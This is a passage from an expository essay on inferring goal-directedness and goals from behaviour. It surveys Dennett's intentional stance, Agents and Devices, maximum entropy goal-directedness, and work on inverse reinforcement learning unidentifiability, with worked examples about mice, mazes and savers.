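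One could also require the system to stay the same inside during the test, as the philosopher David Lewis suggested for dispositions. This deals with the wire, but not with interference from outside. For example, a large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, and it keeps that disposition even when boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation. Tugby gives a similar example of a bird of prey that hunts where the shadows confuse it, so it regularly wounds its prey but never kills. If we judge by what the bird does and would do there, its goal is to wound.

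Saying that the dog would go out if there were no obstacles doesn't show that it is trying to go out. Nobody could list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is anything that keeps the dog in, the claim means only that the dog would go out unless something kept it in, which is true of any dog, including one that is asleep.

These cases are a bigger problem for a definition than for a test. A definition has to be right every time, so a single counterexample, such as the frosty night, can refute it. If someone opens the door whenever the dog paws at it on twenty mild days, and the dog leaves each time, they have good evidence that the dog was trying to get out. They don't need to list every possible obstacle, but they do need to record the conditions they tried.

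### Powers inside and fields outside

Tugby proposes that facts about what the dog would do are true because it is goal-directed, rather than the other way round. He suggests that goal-directedness is a *power*, a real property directed at a certain kind of result whether or not that result ever comes. Salt, for example, is soluble even if it never gets wet. A goal-directed system has a more complicated power, which can operate from various starting points and get round obstacles. When the system fails, something has blocked the power. Tugby takes this directedness to be irreducible, so if he is right, Nagel's plan to translate it into purely mechanical terms can't succeed.

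This explains how there can be a goal without an outcome, but it treats directedness as basic. Critics of a closely related theory object that such basic directedness is no easier to understand than the dispositions it was supposed to explain. Impossible goals are also difficult for this view. The philosopher Douglas Ehring imagined a man, Smith, trying to fly a spaceship faster than light, and it seems odd to say that Smith has a power to do so. Tugby considers treating intentional action as a separate kind of goal-directedness, which would let people aim at the impossible without having powers to achieve it.

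Tugby regards patterns of behaviour, and facts about what a system would do, as evidence of its goal-directedness. Even if he were right, an observer would still have to move the starting point and block the path to find out whether the power was there.

In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), the biologist Daniel McShea argues that a goal-directed thing moves within something larger that guides it, which he calls a field. For example, a bacterium may swim along a gradient of food concentration. The gradient extends well beyond the bacterium, so the bacterium can still follow it wherever a current carries it. This would explain both plasticity and persistence. The theory can also include simple physical systems, since gravity acts on the ball wherever it is in the bowl.

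The two accounts suggest different experiments. If we move the food, the gradient changes and the bacterium turns, as McShea would expect. If we leave the food alone and disable the bacterium's receptors, it wanders, even though the field hasn't changed. The same field doesn't steer a grain of sand. Both the field and the bacterium's own equipment seem necessary, and McShea stresses the field while Tugby stresses the equipment. McShea's account seems less natural for the person saving for a house. She may not have found the house yet, so it's hard to say what field is guiding her deposits.

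Neither account separates a thermostat from a planner, and neither does the disturbance test. In their 1950 reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. When he dodges, the car turns after him. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human or a set of sensors and controls was driving. For their purposes it makes none, which is why one theory could cover animals, machines and perhaps even market prices that return to their old level after a shock. But anyone deciding whether this was attempted murder would need to know whether someone at the wheel wanted the man dead, and they couldn't learn that just from seeing the car follow him each time he dodged.

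## Does assuming a goal predict behaviour better than describing the mechanism?

A man dodging a car cares more about what it will do next than about who is driving. If he assumes it is trying to hit him, he can predict that it will follow him into a field, even though he has never seen it leave the road.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. On his account, there is no further question of whether it *really* has them. If he is right, an observer can often tell whether a system has beliefs and desires without looking inside it. But the value of a prediction depends on what else the observer could have used to make it, so the judgement depends partly on the observer.

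### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. One, the *physical stance*, is to work out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner is using a simple form of this strategy.

An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that it works as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from the time it is set for, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. This method is reliable only while the clock works properly. To predict what a clock full of liquid helium will do, Dennett recommends going back to physics.

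An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, starting with basic desires such as food, comfort and survival. Then they predict that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. Starting from what the system ought to believe and want stops the observer from picking whichever beliefs and desires fit the behaviour. To attribute a false belief or a self-destructive desire, they must separately explain how the system came to have it.

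Dennett applies this strategy widely. It works on chess computers and clams. He also recommends that growers in places with late spring storms plant apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump by assuming that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one.

The existence of a strategy for predicting behaviour doesn't show that it works, since astrologers have one too. If astrology really did predict some people's lives, Dennett would be willing to call those people astrological systems, but as far as anyone knows, there aren't any. Its predictions come true only by luck or because they are vague enough to fit almost anything.

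### The lectern that wants to stay put

If the intentional stance works on lightning, it seems to work on anything. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern in the hall where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would not move, so the intentional stance correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is.

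Dennett answers that attributing a belief and a desire to the lectern adds no predictive power, because we already knew it would do nothing and made up the belief and desire to match. But with people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance lets us predict behaviour we have no other practical way to predict.

This answer objects that the lectern's desire is made up afterwards and that it predicts no better than a rival description. Only the second objection is enough to disqualify the lectern. The observer who waits for the robot to stop also makes up the desire afterwards, but that fault is easy to correct. We could announce today that the lectern wants to stay where it is, and our predictions would come true for years. However, "furniture stays where it is unless somebody moves it" predicts just as well, and also covers the day when two porters carry the lectern away. A goal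 therefore has to predict behaviour better than the best rival description does.

The best alternative to assuming a goal depends on who is predicting. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A human overhears a woman on the telephone asking her husband to bring home some wine, and predicts that a man will soon arrive by car with a bottle. A Martian reaches the same prediction by tracing an enormous number of particles. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett argues that the human's success would seem marvellous to anyone who lacked the intentional stance.

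The Martian's calculation is correct, but covers only the route the man actually takes. If roadworks had sent him another way, or the first shop had been shut, he would probably still have arrived with a bottle. According to Dennett, human affairs contain patterns that persist despite much physical variation, and we describe these patterns when we talk about what people believe and want. Even a Martian who never needed the intentional stance would miss these patterns by not using it.

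### When a pattern is real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) later explained what he took such a pattern to be, starting with a much simpler example. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture has five black bars. The program also changes some dots at random, more in some pictures than in others.

Describing any such picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only nine dots are wrong, we can describe the picture with a short sentence about bars and about 90 bits of exceptions, because it takes about 10 bits to identify one dot out of 900. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient code needs about 730 bits to list the exceptions, which still saves something. If half are wrong, this saves nothing, and nobody could tell the picture from random dots, even though the same program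 printed it. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

Describing each picture by a short name, such as "F", would save nothing in general. He points out that the names would have to be 900 bits long to cover every possible picture of 900 dots.

This also explains what is wrong with the utility function that rewards only the history that occurred. It just restates that history, so it is as long as a description of the behaviour. Shah's version is as long as the policy. But "She wants to buy a house" is much shorter than a list of the saver's deposits, and it also covers deposits she hasn't made yet.

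People rarely list the exceptions. They accept a description such as "bars, with 25% noise", and someone who says that the saver wants a house isn't trying to predict what time of day she makes each payment. How much noise to accept depends on the observer's purposes, so two observers can describe the same system differently without either being wrong.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be enough to translate the system's states into it. Putnam's rock would do badly on this test for long computations, because the program would need a list of labels for the rock's states that grows with the computation.

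### Agents against devices

Dennett never gave a procedure for deciding whether a goal explains a system's behaviour better than the alternatives, but *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does. The paper calls a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal and the actions that serve it. Any system can be described both ways, so the procedure compares how well each description explains what the system did.

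A falling stone is a device by this standard, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, which "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is below the setting, turn on the heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally short. The neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent. A mechanical description would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is four words long. This holds even if the network just reacts to each position without looking ahead, though whether that is enough for rational pursuit is a separate question.

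The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which revises the odds between two hypotheses according to how probable each of them makes the evidence:

1. List the possible devices, and give each a starting weight.
2. List the possible goals, give each a weight, and work out the best actions for each one. Allow the agent to make mistakes at some rate.
3. Find the average probability of the observed actions across all the devices (D), and across all the agents (A).
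4. If the odds were even to begin with, the probability that the system is an agent is A/(A + D).

The averages in step 3 penalise flexibility. A family of hypotheses that could have fitted almost any behaviour has to divide its probability among many possible behaviours, so fitting the one that occurred counts only slightly in its favour.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. There are 24 such contexts with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) different fixed rules. An agent has only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

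When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent models and about 1 in 77 million under the device models. The odds were therefore about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The table gives the results as negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), so a lower number means a better prediction.

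| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another (agents may change goal) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
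| The same path (agents must keep one goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The clumsy 66-step path favoured an agent by almost 100,000 to 1, much more strongly than the direct path did. This is because the longer path contained more evidence, not because clumsiness is a sign of having goals.

The path of the triangle that turned towards a second balloon was overwhelming evidence of either an agent or a device, depending on whether the observer assumed that agents can change their minds. That assumption about agents seems reasonable, since people often change their minds, but the observer had to decide whether to make it before looking at the path.

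The random moves show a different limitation. The calculation considers only agents and devices, so the 92% probability for devices means only that they did less badly than agents. Somebody who assumed that the triangle was rolling a four-sided die would have scored 138.6, better than either family.

For the lectern, the goal and the mechanism would probably score about the same. "It wants to stay where it is" and "it never moves" both predict its behaviour perfectly and are about the same length. The result would then depend on the starting odds, so anyone who wanted to exclude the lectern would have to do so before the calculation began.

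The starting weights also depend on how the observer penalises computation. In an idealised version, Orseau and colleagues consider every device that a computer program could describe, halving the weight for each extra bit of program. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding a standard piece of program that works out the best actions for a goal. Because this addition has a fixed length, the agent hypothesis can only gain a fixed advantage over the device hypothesis, however long the observer watches. If slow programs also lose weight, the opposite may happen. Devices are penalised for their computing time but agents are not penalised for working out the best actions, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate, and they acknowledge that the resulting probability is subjective.

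### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it compares assuming a goal with guessing at random, rather than with describing the mechanism. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices than by random guessing if we assume that it pursues a given utility function, more or less competently.

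In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which side it is on. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1, and missing it has a utility of −1.

A mouse may want cheese and still make mistakes. To allow for this, MacDermott and colleagues take, for every average utility the mouse could achieve, the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) In a single choice like this one, these policies choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β measures how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0 the policy chooses both options equally often, and when β is large it nearly always picks the better one.

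The score comes from the value of β that predicts the mouse best:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln(probability that the policy gave to the mouse's choice) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of options. If there are several decisions, we add up their scores. If a mouse takes the cheese arm with probability *p*, the best-fitting policy does too, so the score is *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

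- At 50%, the best prediction is a coin toss, and the score is 0.
- At 80%, the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is about 0.19 nats.
- At 100%, the policy predicts every choice with certainty, and the score is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats.

The middle case is easy to check. The best β is ln 2, which gives the cheese a weight of 2 and the empty arm a weight of ½, and 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. (The paper labels this policy with 0.8, which is the probability of taking the cheese arm. Its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.)

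MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. The score is zero for a random policy and highest when the system always takes the single best option. Because β can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that reaches it 80% of the time. Such consistent failure is as hard to put down to chance as success, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the mouse wants the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the score a minus sign in these cases.

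Suppose instead that the mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time and scores 0, although the rule "it always turns left" predicts its behaviour perfectly. A toy wired to roll towards the smell of cheese scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that wants cheese. A high MEG therefore shows that assuming the goal predicts behaviour better than chance, but not that it predicts better than the wiring diagram does. Orseau and colleagues make that second comparison.

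When the observer doesn't know which utility function to try, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of them and keep the highest score. If the class includes utilities that depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore use only utilities that depend on other variables, such as the system's location, which is one way to rule out trivial utility functions.

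One test of the measure used a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. An optimal policy scored 37.8 nats when one square counted as the goal, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. The score mostly fell as the goal grew, because hitting a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But when the utility function was not specified in advance, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so a narrower goal than the real one fitted its behaviour better.

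The scores also depend on what kind of mistakes the observer expects. Policies that acted at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 with respect to the actual reward. This is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones in MacDermott and colleagues' model, while these policies acted at random as often at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' experiment make every mistake equally often at a given error rate, so they would probably have fitted these policies better.

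### Readings that any system allows

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that an observer who knows a system's whole policy still can't see at once whether it behaves like an agent. In the paper, the observer may attribute to the system a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, even false ones, whenever its policy would be the best way to reach that goal if those beliefs were true.

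Every system has at least one reading in which its policy is a best one. For example, if nothing the system can do affects its chance of success, every policy is equally good. A stricter test would require a reading in which the system's policy is the *only* best one. But McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones, meaning those that never act at random.

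The proof has two parts. If a policy that mixes two actions is the best possible, each action must be just as good as the mixture, so the policy isn't uniquely best. If a policy is deterministic, we can attribute to the system the belief that any departure from it would make success impossible, which makes the policy uniquely best. The lectern qualifies because we can attribute this belief to it about moving. The mouse that always turns left also qualifies, but the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time does not.

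McGregor and colleagues call this a no-go theorem "in a sense", and they mention *Agents and Devices* as an approach that would have to overcome it. *Agents and Devices* compares limited lists of goals and devices by how well they predict behaviour. The theorem doesn't refute that approach, but it means that only the limits on the lists and the starting weights distinguish agents from everything else. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't distinguish useful readings from silly ones, and they suspect that the answer involves limited memory and computing power.

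More encouragingly, they also show that if a reading fits a system now, an updated version will still fit after the system receives new information. An adaptation of their example shows a surprising feature of this update. Suppose a woman needs to get at least one copy of a document to a colleague. She posts one, which has a 90% chance of arriving, and she can't find out whether it did. When she plans how to send a second copy, only the case in which the first was lost matters, so she should plan as though it was lost.

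An observer who inferred her beliefs from her plan might conclude that she thinks the post has failed, when she actually thinks it probably hasn't. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating *value-laden filtering*, because the beliefs that fit the behaviour reflect the system's goal as well as what it has observed. Even this kind of updating fails for some systems with limited memory.

### A maze without cheese, a black hole and two mice

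*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) tests MacDermott and colleagues' definition on several altered mazes. In one of them there is no cheese for the mouse to find, so every policy is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

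MacDermott and colleagues had already answered this objection by proving that the score is zero whenever a system's choices can't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this maze, so a score of zero doesn't strictly show that the mouse isn't pursuing cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues are right that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness, but this isn't a fault in the measure. A mouse searching for cheese that isn't there is in the same position as Taylor's chemists. Zero is the correct score when the mouse's behaviour in the maze can't show what it wants. Putting cheese in the maze would provide a way to find out.

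In another maze, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The formula covers this case too, though Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the same result applies, since the mouse does choose its path. Both directions have the same utility, so every value of β predicts that the mouse is equally likely to go either way, and the score is 0 even if the mouse always runs left. The score could be higher only if the observer counted "swallowed from the left" and "swallowed from the right" as different outcomes, which raises the question of how finely to describe a goal.

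The case is harder with two mice that can smell the cheese, observe each other's decisions and choose at the same moment. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, so a causal diagram contains a loop, which the usual mathematics of such diagrams doesn't allow. An analyst can use game theory to look for an equilibrium, in which each mouse does the best it can given what the other does, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

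We can solve part of this problem by giving each choice a time. A mouse can react only to moves the other has already made, so every arrow runs from an earlier move to a later one and there is no loop. If the second mouse also follows a fixed policy, we can treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings, like the wind on the cliff, and calculate the score as before.

However, this gives a score only against that rival, and a real mouse would learn. It also requires the observer to know that the second mouse matters. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a mouse moving away from the cheese may be bluffing. Suppose it sets off in the wrong direction 80% of the time to draw its rival away, then doubles back. An observer who recorded only the first move would get a score of 0.19 and take it as evidence that the mouse avoids cheese.

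### What the score describes

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score reflects only how well an observer's formal model fits a system. They also see a tension in basing measures on Dennett's philosophy, because if goals are just a useful way to predict behaviour, it seems wrong to treat them as a hidden quantity that an instrument could detect.

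The scores depend on the observer's choices, but so do many objective measurements. A passenger walking down a train, for example, is moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and perhaps 200 km/h relative to the track. Similarly, once an observer has specified the mouse's options, the utility function and how often the cheese is on each side, anyone who does the calculation will get 0.19.

Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this and still have a good objection, which is that there is no general rule for converting the score for one target into the score for another. Speeds are different, because we can convert a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the track. MacDermott and colleagues prove one connection between scores. If the only way a mouse's moves affect whether it eats is by changing where it ends up, its score for where it ends up must be at least as high as its score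 for eating. This helps us compare a goal with the steps towards it, but not choose between unrelated goals.

Dennett would have rejected the conclusion. He held that beliefs are perfectly objective, although we can discern them only by using the intentional stance. He compared them to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points rather than bits of matter. One critic thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, and another thought they were obviously real. Dennett placed himself between Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs must be structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty, who thought the pattern exists only for its observers. The picture of the bars partly supports Dennett's position. Creatures with different eyes might never notice the bars, but a shorter description of the dots would still exist.

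Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would settle the dispute. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learnt. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that a goal has no unique signature inside a system, since many different sets of weights can do the same job. They acknowledge that they may have used the wrong kind of program. Two toy tasks are also a small basis for a claim about goals in general. Giving each network a few examples and checking its answers would probably have been an easy way to tell them apart.

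Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put systems in realistic simulations and watch how patterns of behaviour develop, rather than try to detect goals. This avoids having to choose a utility function. But anyone who wants to apply the results outside the simulation still has to decide which features of the behaviour will carry over, and the reason for attributing a goal was to help make that decision.

Observers can test how much of a verdict comes from their own choices by varying those choices. The triangle that turned towards a second balloon was an agent only if agents could change their minds, so anyone who called it an agent would have to defend that assumption. Observers can also vary the situation. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of a grid. They suggest checking whether the same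 utility function still predicts the system's behaviour after someone changes its surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to such measures as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions behind them. For the mouse, this would mean reporting that it scored 0.19 nats better than a coin toss for the goal of getting cheese, in a corridor where it could see the cheese and no other mouse was competing for it.

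## Which of the goals that fit is the right one?

A cat crouches at a mousehole. As long as nothing comes out, its behaviour doesn't show whether it is waiting for a mouse, as most people would say, or for a bird, because it could crouch in the same way for either. Israel Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby treats it as a case of *underdetermination*, in which several hypotheses fit all the evidence equally well.

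Both goals are plausible, unlike the utility function that rewards only what happened, because cats want both mice and birds. The two goals also predict the crouching about equally well, so they would score about the same on a measure based on prediction.

An observer can't establish that the cat is waiting for a mouse by saying that it intends to catch one, because nobody can see what the cat intends. As Tugby points out, this answer also isn't available to Nagel and others who hoped to explain goals without mentioning purposes. But the observer can pull a toy mouse out of the hole one day and put a toy bird beside the hole the next. If the cat pounces on both, it may have been waiting for any small prey, in which case both original hypotheses were too narrow.

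### How finely to describe a goal

A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will relieve its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard add that it may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later, and that it may want all the cheese or just the protein in it. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

An observer can answer any of these questions by substitution. If the mouse runs just as fast to a different piece of cheese, it didn't want only the original piece, and if it runs just as fast to bread, it probably didn't want cheese in particular. But one can always add another condition to a goal, so some condition will always be untested. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is a serious problem for any attempt to detect goals, whether by watching behaviour or by looking inside the system.

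It matters less that several goals fit the same behaviour when someone has a particular decision to make. A householder choosing between cheddar and bread for a mousetrap needs to know whether any food will do, but not whether the mouse likes buffalo cheese.

### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

Formal work on inferring goals usually describes a goal as a *reward function*, which gives a number for each step a system takes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why an observer may be unable to identify this function. The first is *experimental* unidentifiability, where two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer watched, but behaviour in a different environment could distinguish them. If the two functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment, the unidentifiability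 is *representational*. For example, counting rewards in cents instead of dollars, or adding the same amount to every step, does not change the behaviour.

There is a less obvious way to change the rewards without changing the best behaviour. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999, and it is known as *potential-based shaping*. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential. If action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, the new reward is:

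R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, the factor by which a reward's value shrinks for each step it is delayed. In effect, the system gains the potential of each state when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so this gives no route an advantage.

Suppose a mouse can go through a doorway to some cheese worth 10, and γ is 0.9. The mouse reaches the cheese on the second step, so the cheese is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the start. If we then give the doorway a potential of 3 and everything else a potential of 0, the mouse gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for entering the doorway and 10 − 3 = 7 for going on to the cheese. The total value at the start is 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9, as before. If the mouse turns back at the doorway, it gets 2.7 and loses 3 one step later, for a total of 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. The same route is therefore best under both reward functions, even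 though the second seems to describe a mouse that likes doorways.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse when this ambiguity matters. It depends on what the observer wants to do with the answer. The two functions give the same predictions for a mouse that always acts optimally, but different ones for a mouse that thinks only one step ahead, because the doorway attracts that mouse only under the second function. An observer therefore also needs to know how the mouse makes decisions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a system can depart from the standard assumptions about decision-making before those assumptions lead to false conclusions about its reward.

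### A saver who hates houses

The person saving for a house moves money into her account every month. Here are three explanations:

- She wants a house and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants above all *not* to own a house, but she always chooses the action that serves her wishes worst.
- What she wants makes no difference, because she would follow this routine whatever she wanted.

All three predict every deposit. They also make the same predictions about what she would do if her bank closed or house prices doubled, so no experiment that changes her circumstances can distinguish between them.

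Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner*, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all the person's biases. If a planner *p* with reward R produces the observed policy, so does the reversed planner −*p* with reward −R, because −*p* treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. More generally, every reward function has some planner that turns it into the observed policy.

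It is natural to reply that the hypothesis about a woman who hates houses and always defeats herself is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply by measuring the complexity of a hypothesis as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Preferring the shortest program doesn't help, for the following reasons:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by running one on the other. This takes only a few extra lines of code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
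2. Anyone who has the policy can build a silly pair in a few lines. One such pair is a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the policy, together with a reward of zero everywhere.
3. So the silly pair is always close to the simplest pair possible.
4. The reversed pair is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

In the case of AlphaGo, simplicity can favour "it wants to win" over a list of numbers, because the list is far longer. But it can't favour "it wants to win" over the silly pair, which can contain the same whole program for winning at Go and then add that the system wants nothing. Orseau and colleagues could similarly rewrite any agent as a device by adding a standard piece of program.

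Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that the sensible pair is much more complicated than the silly one, though this is a conjecture because nobody has a precise definition of "sensible". In one experiment, people offered different prices for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify not only what people would pay, as a policy does, but also how much of each price was a mistake, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's other results also assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design a language in which any chosen pair is very short.

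Which explanation is right matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the saver, though not to someone who only wants to predict her as she is now. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would do its best to keep her from ever owning a house.

### Moving the cheese

Most competing goals are easier to separate than these. Suppose a mouse has always found cheese in the north-east corner of a maze and always goes straight there. It may be seeking the cheese, the corner or the smell. The table shows where the mouse would go under each goal if somebody rearranged the maze and the mouse could see all of it from the start.

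| Rearrangement | Cheese | That corner | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese to the south-west | South-west | North-east | South-west |
| Leave the cheese in the north-east under an airtight glass cover, and put a cloth that smells of cheese in the south-west | North-east | North-east | South-west |
| Put the covered cheese in the south-west and the cloth in the south-east | South-west | North-east | South-east |

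The last arrangement separates all three goals in a single run, but the result can still be misread. A mouse that wants cheese might go to the cloth because it normally finds cheese by smell. Over several runs it should learn that the cloth is useless, whereas a mouse that simply likes the smell should keep going back. If the walls hide the cheese, a mouse that wants it may also try the north-east corner first, because the cheese has always been there.

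"That corner" is ambiguous too. Starting the mouse from a different place would show whether it is heading for the corner or repeating a memorised series of turns. If it is heading for a corner, rotating the whole maze by half a turn would show whether that is a corner of the maze or of the room.

Amin and Singh prove how much an experimenter can learn by choosing environments in this way. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y* is slightly rewarding too and happens to lie on the way. The experimenter can add walls to tell these explanations apart and to learn how much the agent likes *y*. For instance, the agent might settle for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away.

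If the experimenter can build any environment, the method is quick. They first find the agent's favourite and least favourite squares by letting it choose between pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Then, for every other square, they let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst square. They adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows how much it values the square. Many of these tests can run in one environment, so the number of environments grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of squares and ε is the error allowed. For 100 squares and an error of 1%, about 21 environments would be enough.

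This result depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent acts optimally in every environment, so it must know how each one works.
- Its reward function stays the same throughout.
- The experimenter can build strange environments, such as one where a step from one corner lands in the opposite corner.
- The experimenter sees the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in squares it never visits.
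- Rewards depend only on the square the agent reaches and aren't the same everywhere. This excludes shaping, which also depends on the square the agent leaves.

Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic version, in which the experimenter could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in a square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even for the best method they tried. After 25 mazes that their algorithm chose to be as informative as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random.

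Inferring a goal from behaviour depends mostly on the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Without it, an agent that hates cheese but always acts against its own preferences would be indistinguishable, in every maze, from one that loves cheese.

### When the observer can't run the test

An observer often has to predict what a system will do in a new environment without first testing it there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer from the system's past behaviour. They start from the generous assumptions that the observer knows the system's utility function, that the system maximises it, and that the system has learnt exactly what each of its decisions leads to in its training environment.

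Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. Two in five patients have a certain blood pressure, and for them A always works and B works half the time. Suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to that level.

The training data don't establish that A is the better choice, even though it looks like the obvious one. Most of these patients would otherwise have had a different blood pressure, and the data don't show how either treatment would work for them at the new one. The AI may have assumptions about this, but the observer doesn't know what they are. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything in the training data. By their equations, in one model A would work for 80% of patients on the drug and B for 20%,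 so an AI with that model would choose A. In the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%, so the AI would choose B.

To rule out B, the observer has to show that A would look better to the AI under every model that fits. In the worst case, A's advantage over B is:

(share of patients who had that blood pressure and whom A helped) + (share who had it and whom B failed) − 1

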